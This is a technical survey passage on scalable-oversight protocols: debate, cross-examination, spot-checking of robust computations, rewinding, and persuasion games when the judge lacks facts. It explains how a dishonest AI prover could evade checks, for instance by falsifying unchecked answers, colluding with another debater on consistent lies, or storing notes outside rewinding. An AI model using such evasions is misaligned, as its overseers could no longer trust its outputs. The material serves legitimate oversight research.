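Alice must also be unable to predict which entries the judge will check. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, study proofs that Alice sends in a single message. Their protocol for robust computations uses a secret key to hide which entries the judge checks. They show that if the judge instead uses a fixed public procedure with short public parameters, a small number of queries is not enough, even for a majority vote. Alice can leave the answers that the judge will check unchanged and falsify the rest.

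### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are secure against provers with unlimited computing power. These use interactive proofs of proximity, in which the judge reads only a few entries of a long input and has to reject an input only if it is far from every valid one. If all the questions to the lawyer are known from the start, Alice can use an ordinary interactive proof to show that she has reported the right questions.

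Follow-up questions are harder. Suppose the lawyer answers 1,000 questions and the answers determine the next 1,000. A second proof of proximity would guarantee only that Alice's reported follow-ups fit *some* list close to the lawyer's true first-round answers, not that they are the right ones. Many lists are that close, and changing a single first-round answer could change many follow-ups. Alice can therefore wait to see what the judge asks and then choose the list that suits her.

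To prevent this, Alice has to send a *checksum* of each round's list at the start, and each later proof must also show that the list matches its checksum. No two lists close to the true one have the same checksum. For example, suppose a list can differ from the truth in at most one yes-or-no answer, and let the checksum be the sum of the positions of all the yeses. Changing answer 17 from no to yes raises the sum by 17, and no other single change does the same. Chen and colleagues use error-correcting codes to get the same effect when many answers may differ.

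With *d* rounds of dependent questions, the number of queries rises to roughly *d*/ε, so five rounds at ε = 1 percent take about 500 queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Part of the judge's other work grows with the product of ε, the total number of questions, and the depth of the computation. For a million questions at ε = 1 percent, that product is 10,000 times the depth.

### One query to a polynomial

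Chen and colleagues' other protocol works for computations that are not robust, provided the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Alice commits to one polynomial, *G*, that encodes all the questions in the computation and another, *F*, that encodes the answers. She proves that these questions and answers lead to her verdict. The judge then picks a random number *u*, asks Alice for *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*), and asks the oracle the single question *G*(*u*). If even one of the answers in *F* is wrong, *F* differs from the correct polynomial almost everywhere, so the oracle's answer will almost certainly differ from *F*(*u*). With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, Alice's chance of passing this check with a wrong answer in *F* is below one in 10³⁰.

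Barbara and colleagues' argument does not apply here because it relies on flipping a single oracle answer. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so two low-degree oracles cannot differ in just one answer.

However, *G*(*u*) is usually not one of the computation's actual queries. The oracle has to answer at arbitrary points of the field, which a lawyer cannot do, because a point such as (17, 52) does not correspond to a real passage. The protocol is better suited to databases. Chen and colleagues note that a standard method extends any database to a low-degree polynomial, although someone the judge trusts would have to compute the extension. They present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

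### Is robustness easier to get than an honest opponent?

The objection that debate needs equally able debaters is weaker than Chen and colleagues suggest, since only the debater who is right has to play perfectly. The objection about truthfulness is stronger, because if both debaters want the judge to approve a bad contract, Bob will not mention the bad passage. A single-prover protocol protects the judge even when no AI system is on the judge's side.

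In exchange, the computation must be robust. Chen and colleagues consider this requirement natural for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a verdict that depends on a few of their answers means little. They suggest that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer.

That does not work for the contract. Suppose five lawyers review each of the 1,024 passages, giving 5,120 answers. Three wrong answers about the same passage, less than 0.06 percent of the total, are enough to reverse the verdict. At that level of robustness, 1/ε is more than 1,700, so the judge would need more than the 1,024 queries it takes to ask one lawyer about every passage. A majority vote protects against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its false answers on one passage. Chen and colleagues leave open how to model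 redundancy formally.

Robustness can also depend on the case. Changing 1 percent of 10,000 answers cannot change the majority if the split is 6,000 to 4,000, but it can if the split is 5,010 to 4,990, and the judge does not know the split in advance. Chen and colleagues' definition requires robustness on every possible input. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) requires it only for the input at hand, which is more realistic, but the judge must then decide whether the condition holds.

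The honest prover also needs to be very accurate. In the spot-checking protocol, the judge rejects if even one checked answer differs from the lawyer's. An honest AI system that predicts the lawyer's answers correctly 99 percent of the time would fail a test of 200 answers about 87 percent of the time.

The judge must also have a description of the computation and lack only the computing power to run it. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how to handle tasks that nobody knows how to perform, although these are among the tasks people most want help supervising.

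Guan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *How to Avoid Debate*, say that the protocols in that paper require substantially more work from the judge than debate does. They reduce this work by letting the judge rewind the prover. The judge saves an AI system's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks another. The system has no memory of the first question, so it cannot adapt its second answer to it. Rewinding removes the need for cryptography, but a prover can still cheat if it can store notes somewhere the judge does not rewind.

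In their experiment, the oracle was a classifier of handwritten digits, modelled on the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. The largest computation called it about 67 million times. Across computations of all sizes, the judge made a median of about 76 queries, with a chance of error of 2⁻⁴⁰. With spot checks, 76 samples would make the chance of error that small only if a false result required about 30 percent of the answers to be wrong. This suggests that the computations tested were much more robust than the one in the 1 percent example, but the experiment does not show that real supervision tasks are as robust.

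Goldwasser and Kalai, and independently Chiesa and colleagues, have the oracle sign its answers, which removes the need for either robustness or an honest opponent. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the signer can produce. If the lawyer signs every answer, Alice cannot alter one without forging a signature, and the judge does not have to ask the lawyer anything. But the lawyer must answer every question in the computation. With spot checks, an accurate enough AI system could predict most of the answers, and the lawyer would have to confirm only a few hundred.

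Signatures can also help a judge with missing information. If someone had signed each of the 1,024 numbers that Judge B cannot see, along with its position in the list, Alice could give B the signed numbers. B would then check the signatures and add up the numbers, but would have to trust whoever signed them.

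## Doubly-efficient debate: checking a long computation with few human judgments

Bob can save the judge a lot of work by pointing to the one bad passage in a contract, but he has to find it first, and the 2018 theorem doesn't limit how much computation that may take. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced *doubly-efficient debate* in 2023. In this model, the honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself and the judge needs far less than the task, while the dishonest debater may still use any amount.

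Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A developer training an AI system to do this needs every passage to be right, but cannot pay lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same model, gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but wrote New York state laws in which a few key phrases, unnoticed by the legislators who passed them, gave him enormous power. The post compares debate to having an equally skilled opponent of Moses take part in the drafting.

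### Instructions, questions and costs

The model consists of a set of instructions *M*, an input *x* and an oracle *O* that represents human judgment. Formally, *M* is a machine that can put yes-or-no questions to *O*, each in a single step. In practice, *M* would be a plan in ordinary language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and writes this plan:

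1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
3. Combine the results with a random-effects model, a statistical method that allows the true effect to differ between studies.
4. Measure what accounts for the differences between the studies.

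The input *x* is the existing literature. A computer can do the statistics, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgment, so *M* queries *O* on that question for each study. Let *M*ᴼ(*x*) be the answer that *M* reaches using *O*'s answers. Alice claims *M*ᴼ(*x*) is yes, and Bob claims it is no.

If *M* takes *T* steps, running it once with real people could require up to *T* human answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore measure a debate protocol by the honest debater's running time, the judge's running time and the number of questions the judge puts to *O*. The table gives their three main results without constant factors. *S* is the memory *M* uses, *l* is the length of a question to *O*, and *K* measures how sensitive *M* is to changes in *O*'s answers.

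| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's questions to *O* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | constant |
| Cross-examination, fixed human answers | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | constant |
| Cross-examination, varying human answers | *K*² *T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

### Predicting what people would say

The debaters may also query *O*, perhaps millions of times, but this takes no human time. AI systems learn a good deal about human judgment from their training data, so when Alice queries *O*, she is predicting what a person would answer. Only the judge's queries go to real people, so the amount of human work depends on how many questions the judge asks, however long Alice's computation is. After training, the developer still runs debates, but without human judges, and trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

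The judge needs real people to check Alice's predictions because she may lie about them. But the model still assumes that an honest debater can predict human answers on any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems' abilities, and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough. Suppose *O* gives fixed answers and Alice predicts 10,000 of them, each with 99.9 percent accuracy. She will make ten mistakes on average, and her chance of making none is about 1 in 22,000. Bob can win by pointing to any one mistake, even if correcting it would not change her conclusion.

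### Halving with a feasible number of steps

The halving protocol is the game from the PSPACE proof, played on a computation short enough for the debaters to run. With *T* = 1,000,000, Alice states 20 midpoints before the dispute narrows to one step. An honest Alice runs *M* once and keeps a record. An honest Bob checks both halves of a million steps, then both halves of 500,000, and so on, for a total of fewer than two million steps. In the 2018 game, Bob might have had to run the machine for 2⁹⁹⁹ steps.

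The judge reads the midpoints and checks the last step, consulting a person only if that step is a question to *O*. Reading the midpoints can still be a lot of work, since 20 midpoints total 200,000 bits if *M* uses 10,000 bits of memory.

### Cross-examination

*Cross-examination* means questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot see one another's answers. The developer can run several copies or, with fewer resources, delete the earlier messages before asking the next question. Barnes and Christiano proposed the technique in 2020 for debaters with unlimited computing power.

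In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, Alice writes out every step of *M*. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge reads only the entries that step depends on. If Alice's answer is false, her transcript must contain a wrong step, and an honest Bob finds it by running *M* himself. If she has followed *M* correctly, any step Bob names will pass the check.

For the list of 1,024 numbers, the transcript could be a series of running totals. Suppose the first 16 entries add up to 780 and entry 17 is 39. The next total should be 819, but Alice writes 820 to reach her false total of 50,000. Bob names line 17, and Judge A adds 39 to 780 and sees that Alice is wrong.

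If Alice could change the transcript after hearing Bob's choice, she would say that the previous total was 781. Line 17 would then pass, and the error would move to an earlier line that nobody is checking. Having her write the transcript before Bob chooses prevents this. So does asking a fresh copy of Alice for each total, because a copy asked about the first 16 entries cannot tell whether Bob named line 16 or line 17. The copies can agree on false totals in advance, but if the final total is false, at least one line must be wrong.

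Alice has to produce the whole transcript, even though the judge can skip most of it. In their later work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice. If Alice had written software, for example, she would also have to supply documentation that answered in advance every plausible criticism of every part of the code. For some computations, any transcript that people could follow would be too long to write.

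### When people disagree

Experts may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle whose answers vary, as if each question went to a randomly chosen person. The output of *M* then varies too. The correct answer is yes if *M* outputs yes with probability above 2/3, and no if that probability is below 1/3.

Varying answers give Alice a new way to cheat, like choosing convenient noise in a simulation. If three quarters of experts would call a certain study flawed, both answers are plausible, and she could pick whichever one favours her conclusion, study by study. The protocol prevents this by making the debaters toss a coin together:

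1. Alice states the probability that the answer is yes, say 0.75.
2. Alice and Bob each choose a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, she records a yes. Otherwise she records a no. Here, 0.43 is below 0.75, so she records a yes.
4. Bob may stop the debate at this point if he thinks her probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many randomly chosen people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 0.75, and Bob wins if it is not.

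If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the transcript decides the outcome. The combined number is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 as long as at least one debater chooses at random, so a dishonest debater cannot bias it. Alice can still lie about the probabilities, but Bob can have the judge check any one of them.

### Small errors that add up

No sample gives an exact probability, so Alice can get away with small errors. Over *T* steps, errors of about 1/*T* each can add up to a large change in the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *M* to be *K-Lipschitz*, which means that for every input *x* and every other oracle *O*′,

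|P[*M*ᴼ(*x*) = 1] − P[*M*ᴼ′(*x*) = 1]| < *K* · (the largest difference between *O* and *O*′ on any question)

where 1 stands for yes and P for probability. If every answer's probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability that *M* says yes shifts by less than *K* percentage points.

If *M* picks one of 1,000 people at random and reports that person's answer, *K* is about 1. If *M* asks all 1,000 and reports whether the number of yeses is odd, *K* is more than 400, because an error rate of 0.1 percent per answer makes the result wrong about 43 percent of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly compare an average with an odd-or-even count, and conclude that asking for the latter is almost meaningless when the answers are uncertain.

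Majority votes fall in between. Suppose *M* puts one question to 1,000 random people and reports the majority view. If opinion is almost evenly divided, *K* is about 25.

The condition limits how much undetected lies can change the result. As long as each of Alice's probabilities is within 1/*d* of the true one, the debate runs as *M* would with a slightly different oracle, so her errors shift the result by less than *K*/*d*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set *d* = 150*K*, which keeps the shift below 1/150. A larger error at any step will probably show up in Bob's estimate, and then in the judge's sample. They prove that, even allowing for unlucky samples, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5.

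### How large the constant is

When Bob stops the debate, the judge collects

*r* = 192 · *d*² · log 100

answers to the disputed question. The logarithm is natural, as the probability bound in the proof requires. For *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and *d*² is 22,500, so *r* = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. Doubling *K* quadruples this number. For the closely divided majority vote, with *K* = 25, it is about 12 billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

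The number of human judgments is constant in that it does not grow with *T*, but it can still be large. A caffeine review with 2,000 studies and one question about each would need 2,000 human answers if people did all the judging. With the published constants, a single challenge in the debate could need about 20 million, or 10,000 times as many. For *K* = 1, debate saves human effort only when running *M* directly would take more than about 20 million human answers.

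The sample has to be this large because the test is strict. If Alice said 75 percent, the judge rules against her unless between 74.83 and 75.17 percent of the raters agree. The honest debaters also have to estimate every probability. In the proof, they do this by simulating even more answers, about 80 million per step when *M* takes a million steps.

Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error than the one in the proof, would reduce the judge's sample to about 3.3 million with the same *d*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The Lean version uses different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust that version's constants. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description that accompanies the code, the Lean version covers the protocol's correctness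 and counts only oracle queries as time. It also requires *M* to be stable only on the input at hand, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) described the theorem as fairly simple and the paper as "just a baby step".

More raters or better constants do not help if *M* is very sensitive. Any machine that takes *T* steps satisfies the condition with *K* proportional to *T*, but the number of questions the judge must answer then grows with *T*², whereas running *M* directly takes at most *T* questions. Debate saves questions on long computations only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. On their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the theorem informally, saying that a constant number of human judgments is enough for any problem a probabilistic algorithm can solve, without mentioning this condition.

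### A plan that Alice writes herself

If the researcher has no plan and only asks whether caffeine improves learning, Alice has to propose a plan, justify each step and carry it out. Her plan and its justification are a *witness*, a solution that others can check, like the selection of numbers that proves the answer to an NP problem is yes. *M* now consists of two instructions, to check that every step of the plan is clearly correct and to execute the plan.

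The debate then proceeds as before, with the same bounds. Bob doesn't need a plan of his own, because he can win by finding a wrong step in Alice's. The theorem assumes the honest Alice starts with a good plan, so its bounds don't include the time she needs to find one. If she cannot find a plan that people would approve, she cannot win, even if the answer is yes.

### Measuring the sensitivity of a single argument

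The published Lipschitz condition must hold for every input, and the debaters must know *K* in advance because it determines the size of the judge's sample. A later protocol by Li and colleagues replaces this worst-case condition with a test of the particular argument Alice makes. Their oracle gives fixed answers, so the test concerns mistaken sub-claims rather than variation between people.

Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too delicately on these answers, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim, which Alice has to break down in turn. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the claim that remains.

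The measure of delicacy is *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. Bob can compute weights that achieve this minimum and pick sub-claims with probabilities proportional to them. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form one of these sets, so he picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

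Suppose Alice's claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support the claim, so Bob finds a wrong answer at least a quarter of the time by checking one of the 66 at random. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 gives ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and ρ is 50. If the claim requires all 99 sub-claims to be true, ρ is 99. Chen and colleagues' robustness condition is a special case, since a computation that tolerates errors in 1 percent of its answers has a ρ of at most 100.

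If the limit on ρ is 4 and there are five rounds, a false claim leads to a false final sub-claim with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Repeating the debate about 3,070 times catches Alice with 95 percent probability, and each repetition can require one human judgment. With 99 sub-claims at every stage, the complete breakdown would have about 9.5 billion final questions. The 2023 protocol could check the claim with one human judgment, but Alice would have to write out the answers to all of these questions. The new protocol therefore requires less work from the debaters but more human judgments.

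Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is a black box. If every step has a ρ of at least 4 and all the final questions are different, Bob and the judge together need about 820 queries to be right 90 percent of the time. This bound counts Bob's predictions as well as the judge's questions, so it is consistent with the 2023 protocol, in which Bob makes billions of predictions. The bound holds for each problem, not only the hardest ones, so Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal.

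The sensitivity test also rejects some true claims. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, Alice is right but loses unless she can find an argument that depends less on individual judgments. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, because an argument that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgments deserves suspicion.

The restriction comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work on prover-estimator debate, which uses an equivalent condition. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of the restriction. The error had affected the main theorem.

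### The correct answer is whatever *M* and *O* produce

All of these theorems define the correct answer as the one that *M* gives when *O* answers its questions. The explicit standard in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* is that training with debate should create the same incentives as training with unlimited human judgment. The theorems can show that debate is about as reliable as having people answer every question in the computation, but they assume nothing about whether those people are right.

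Suppose *O* is a clerk who reads out the 1,024 numbers, and *M* adds them up. The true total is 49,999, but the clerk always misreads entry 17 as 40 instead of 39, so *M* outputs 50,000. Under the theorem, 50,000 is the correct answer, and a debater who claims 49,999 is dishonest and will lose to a competent opponent.

The same thing can happen in the caffeine review. Suppose a researcher invented the data for one trial. Alice has recognised the signs, but only 5 percent of raters would see a clear flaw. To play honestly in the protocol's sense, she must report a probability of 0.05. If she reports 0.95 because she knows the trial is worthless, Bob stops the debate, the judge's sample comes back close to 5 percent, and Alice loses. Sampling 20 million raters measures their average opinion very precisely but does not correct it.

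The researcher could improve *M* by having Alice attach her evidence to each question. This helps if raters can recognise the fraud once they see the evidence. If they cannot, their mistaken answers to the longer question still define correctness in the theorem.

Suppose the trial's data are genuine in one possible world, while in another its author invented them so skilfully that no rater could tell. *O* gives the same answers in both worlds, so *M*ᴼ(*x*) is also the same, although caffeine may improve learning in only one of them. The raters are therefore missing information about caffeine. The theorems, however, are about limited computation, because the judge could find *M*ᴼ(*x*) without any further information by running *M* and asking people every question.

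If *O* includes search results or sensor readings, it can give the judge facts that people do not know. The judge then has to trust those sources, because the theorem assumes their answers are correct too.

The definition does little harm for some questions. Whether a passage in a contract is ambiguous, for example, may depend only on how competent readers understand it. The definition is more of a problem for a question like whether caffeine improves learning, because the answer doesn't depend on what the raters believe.

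Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle oracles that are wrong on some questions. They also suggest looking for a way to distinguish inherent randomness from a lack of knowledge. If three quarters of experts say a study has a clear flaw, the experts may disagree about what counts as clear, or the remaining quarter may have missed a mistake that they would accept once someone pointed it out. In both cases *O* answers yes with probability 0.75, and the protocol treats them alike.

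## Factual claims the judge cannot check

Suppose the correct answer in the caffeine review is determined by the facts about caffeine rather than by the raters' opinions. If the judge has only the debaters' words to go on, no debate can be both complete and sound. Judge B's hidden list is the simplest case of this.

### The same game in both worlds

Suppose there are two possible lists. In the first, entry 17 is 40 and the total is 50,000. The second list is the same except that entry 17 is 39, so the total is 49,999. Alice claims the total is 50,000 whichever list is real. She and Bob know which list is real, but B does not.

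Let *J*(*t*) be the probability that B accepts Alice's claim after hearing the transcript *t*. *J* can be any function, however long it would take to compute. Alice wants to maximize *J*(*t*) and Bob wants to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum. Every finite zero-sum game has a *value*, *V*, which here means that Alice has a strategy that wins with probability at least *V* whatever Bob does, and Bob has one that keeps her probability of winning at or below *V* whatever she does.

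1. B cannot see the list, so *J* is the same function in both worlds.
2. The debaters can say anything, so the same statements are open to them in both worlds.
3. The two games are therefore identical and have the same value *V*.
4. Completeness requires that an honest Alice can win with probability at least 2/3 when the first list is real, so *V* is at least 2/3.
5. Soundness requires that an honest Bob can hold her to at most 1/3 when the second list is real, so *V* is at most 1/3.

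No number satisfies both conditions. The same is true for any other pair of thresholds, as long as the one for true claims is higher than the one for false claims.

Alice can cheat by changing 39 to 40 in her copy of the list and then arguing exactly as an honest Alice would with the first list. This takes no more computation than arguing honestly, so limiting the debaters' computing power does not help B.

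With optimal play, B wrongly rejects the true claim with probability 1 − *V* and wrongly accepts the false one with probability *V*. These probabilities add up to 1, so if the lists are equally likely, B does no better than a coin toss. If B thinks the first list is nine times as likely as the second, B can be right 90 percent of the time by accepting the claim without listening, and no way of judging the debate improves on that.

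A human-judgment oracle does not help if the person behind it has not seen the list either, because that person would give the same answers in both worlds. More rounds only make the transcript longer. Cross-examination exposes contradictions, but Alice's false list contains none. If B asks 1,024 isolated copies of Alice for one entry each, the copies can agree beforehand to say 40 for entry 17 and tell the truth about the rest. Their answers will add up to 50,000, as they would if the first list were real.

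Judge A's verdict depends on the list as well as the transcript. If a debate ends with Alice saying that entry 17 is 40, she wins when the first list is real and loses when the second is. The value of A's game is therefore 1 in the first world and 0 in the second.

A similar result holds for games that are not zero-sum. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2021), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, consider a planner who has to learn a fact from parties who already know it. For example, a government might consult a construction firm and an environmental group about the impact of a project. If the parties have the same preferences and the same evidence in two states of the world, any rules the planner sets will have the same equilibria in both. (In an equilibrium, no party can gain by changing strategy alone.)

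Some of these equilibria may be truthful. B could fine Alice and Bob heavily unless they report the same total. Both reporting the true total would then be an equilibrium, but so would both reporting 50,000 whatever the list contained. Zero-sum games don't allow even this possibility of a truthful equilibrium, because all their equilibria have the same value.

### One fact that nobody can fake

Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small parts of a very large question, but they attach a condition: "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". B's debate does not meet this condition.

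A very small amount of such context can be enough. In a game that Irving and colleagues built for human players, two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Each debater may reveal one real pixel during the debate. Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who must argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. If a debater makes a false claim about a pixel, the opponent can win by revealing it, so leaving a claim unchallenged amounts to accepting it. The game's designers played it only informally, but found it extremely difficult to lie.

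One genuine entry would do the same for Judge B. After ten halvings, Bob would reveal that entry 17 is 39, and Alice would lose.

If nobody can reveal anything, B can still reach a correct verdict on whether the debate can settle the total. The answer is no with either list, and B can work that out. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding debaters who admit ignorance and successfully argue that it is justified. They warn that although developers will notice if debaters plead ignorance so often that debate is useless, they may not notice a debater who should have pleaded ignorance but gave a confident answer, if the opponent could not win by pointing this out.

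### When lying costs the debater something

The equal-value argument assumes that debaters care only about the verdict. Suppose instead that a debater gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing or conceding, with *c* subtracted for telling a lie. If Alice and Bob disagree, B tosses a coin. A liar then gets 1/2 − *c* on average, so the debater who is wrong does better to concede only if *c* is more than 1/2. In that case B is right every time, without learning anything directly about the list.

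Such a disadvantage could arise because AI systems may argue less well for things they do not believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports such an effect on questions with no agreed answer. This effect might also help explain why judges in experiments can learn from debates about texts they cannot see. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, though they call this tentative because they did not vary the judge's access to information.

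These results are compatible with the equal-value argument, which applies to debaters who lie as well as possible. Current debaters may be worse at inventing a convincing text than at describing a real one, but training them to win also trains them to get better at inventing.

A developer could also impose the penalty through the scoring. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a post on an AI forum, proposes giving a debater one point for apparently defeating the previous argument and taking two points from the debater whose argument was defeated. Under this scheme, a debater with a bad argument should concede rather than try to win the points back. But the human awards the points from the transcript, so B would score Alice's claim about entry 17 the same way with either list.

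The post also discusses a hypothetical tool that could detect lying inside a neural network. The tool would help B because its readings would differ between the two worlds. According to the post, penalties based on such a tool fit badly with zero-sum debate, in which one debater is always supposed to be dishonest. Irving and colleagues allow both debaters to give the same answer, so neither is forced to lie. But they advise against rewarding both debaters for appearing honest, because without an independent test of honesty, they could collude on lies that sound consistent.

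### When the truth comes out later

B's problem also changes if someone will eventually open the list and the debaters' rewards depend on its contents. B knows no more than before when giving the verdict, but Alice's reward for the same transcript now differs between the two worlds.

The penalty has to grow as the chance of discovery shrinks. Banerjee and Chen (2022), in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, consider a lie that could gain someone up to $1 and has a 10 percent chance of being refuted. Deterring it by punishment alone may take a fine of at least $10. If someone opened the list after one debate in a thousand, the fine would have to be $1,000. Banerjee and Chen avoid such large fines with elaborate rules in which the parties predict one another's refutations, but they do not offer these rules as a practical procedure.

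A developer can later penalize a debater's dishonesty only on questions that somebody eventually answers. If the debater can tell which questions those are, the penalties give it no reason to be honest about the others. Human advisers present a similar problem. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a paper on advisers' conflicts of interest, explains that fear of losing future business discourages dishonesty when clients can easily judge the adviser's performance afterwards. The effect is less obvious for doctors, lawyers and financial advisers, whose work is hard to assess even in hindsight, although some economic theory suggests that reputation can limit fraud among them too.

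### Debaters who know different things

Alice and Bob both know the whole list, but when each debater knows only part of the truth, a judge can sometimes learn from them without proof, penalties or the truth being revealed later. *Eliciting Information from Opposing Factions* (2022) gives an example in which the judge recovers half the value of the missing information.

Suppose Alice and Bob each privately draw a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the judge wants to side with whoever has the higher number. The judge announces that the higher reported number will win, unless the two reports differ by more than 1/2, in which case the lower one will win. If Bob reports honestly, Alice has a 1/2 chance of winning whatever she reports, so she gains nothing by lying. The same is true for Bob if Alice is honest. If both are honest, the judge sides with the person who has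 the higher number three times out of four.

This fails if one debater knows the other's number. If Alice reports 0.9, Bob can win by reporting 0.1. Debaters that are copies of the same network usually know the same facts.

### When only the truth can be proved

The remaining solution is to make some statements possible in only one of the two worlds. For example, if Alice holds signed entries of the list, she can hide an entry but can't forge one. Economists have studied such situations since the 1980s as *persuasion games*. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009) defines these as games in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence the buyers' actions.

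The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) describes a 1986 model by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. In the model, a seller knows the quality of a product and may be vague about it but may not lie. For example, the seller may say that petrol has an octane content of at least 70 when the true figure is higher. The buyer should read every claim in the way least favourable to the seller, so that "not more than 30% fat" means exactly 30%.

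If quality can be low, medium or high, a seller with a high-quality product will prove that it is high. A seller who proves only that quality is "medium or high" must then have a medium-quality product, and a seller who proves nothing must have a low-quality one. Under reasonable assumptions, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer does as well as if they knew the quality.

If Alice claims that the list adds up to *at least* 50,000 and hides entry 17, B should likewise assume that entry 17 has the lowest possible value. This assumption is fair only if B knows that Alice has the signed entry. If she never received it, B may reject a true claim.

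The judge depends less on this kind of suspicion when there are two opposed parties. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) attributes to Milgrom and Roberts the result that, when two senders have fully verifiable information, there is an equilibrium in which at least one of them discloses the truth in every state and the decision maker does as well as with full information. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) explains why opposed interests help. If each sender can reveal everything, neither will accept a lower payoff than full revelation would bring. Since one sender's gain is the other's loss, neither can get a higher payoff than that.

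Adding a debater can leave the judge worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosing verifiable facts is costly, each debater may disclose less because it expects the other to disclose more.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on training with feedback from AI judges, gives its judge a rule similar to the sceptical buyer's. The judge decides whether Alice's answer to a mathematical problem is correct, without access to search. It may accept standard undergraduate facts without proof, but it must mark her solution wrong if she relies on an advanced outside result without proving it completely, because the result might not exist. The judge cannot look up a theorem but can try to check a proof, so the rule turns a problem of missing information into one of limited computation.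 It also makes the judge reject some correct solutions that cite real theorems.

### How much has to be provable?

Banerjee, Chen and Sun consider a setting where all parties know what evidence exists in each state and the planner can impose fines. They show that if even one party has a document that is available in only one of two states, the planner can set rules that lead to different outcomes in the two.

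More evidence may be necessary when its availability depends on chance. Banerjee and Chen describe a court that has to decide whether damages are medium or high. The plaintiff knows the answer and may have a document proving that damages are not low. The plaintiff has this document 60 percent of the time if damages are medium and 40 percent of the time if they are high. A plaintiff with medium damages can hide the document a third of the times they have it, so that it appears in 40 percent of cases, as it would if damages were high. Banerjee and Chen call this a *perfect deception* and prove that no set of rules can reliably separate the two states.

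If high damages have even a small chance of producing a document that medium damages never produce, a plaintiff with medium damages can no longer perfectly imitate one with high damages. The defendant, who knows the true damages, can then bet on what the plaintiff will produce, at odds that would lose money if damages were high.

### Five facts and two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, study a listener who doesn't know the facts and has time to hear only a few of them. Each of five equally important facts favours debater 1 or debater 2, and the listener wants to side with the debater who has at least three. Both debaters know all five facts. They cannot lie, and each may reveal only facts in their own favour. The listener hears two arguments in total.

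The five facts give 32 possible states. If debater 1 wins by presenting any two favourable facts, the listener is wrong in the ten states where debater 1 has exactly two. A better rule requires the two facts to come from the same group, either {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}. Any three facts include two from the same group, so debater 1 can still win whenever at least three facts are favourable. Under this rule, the listener is wrong only in the four states where debater 1 has exactly two favourable facts and both are in the same group.

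| How the listener decides | States with a wrong verdict, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Debater 1 presents any two facts | 10 |
| Both debaters present one fact at the same time (best rule) | 5 |
| Debater 1 presents two facts from the same group | 4 |
| Debater 1 presents one fact, then debater 2 replies with one (best rule) | 3 |
| Debater 1 names three facts, then debater 2 disproves one | 0 |

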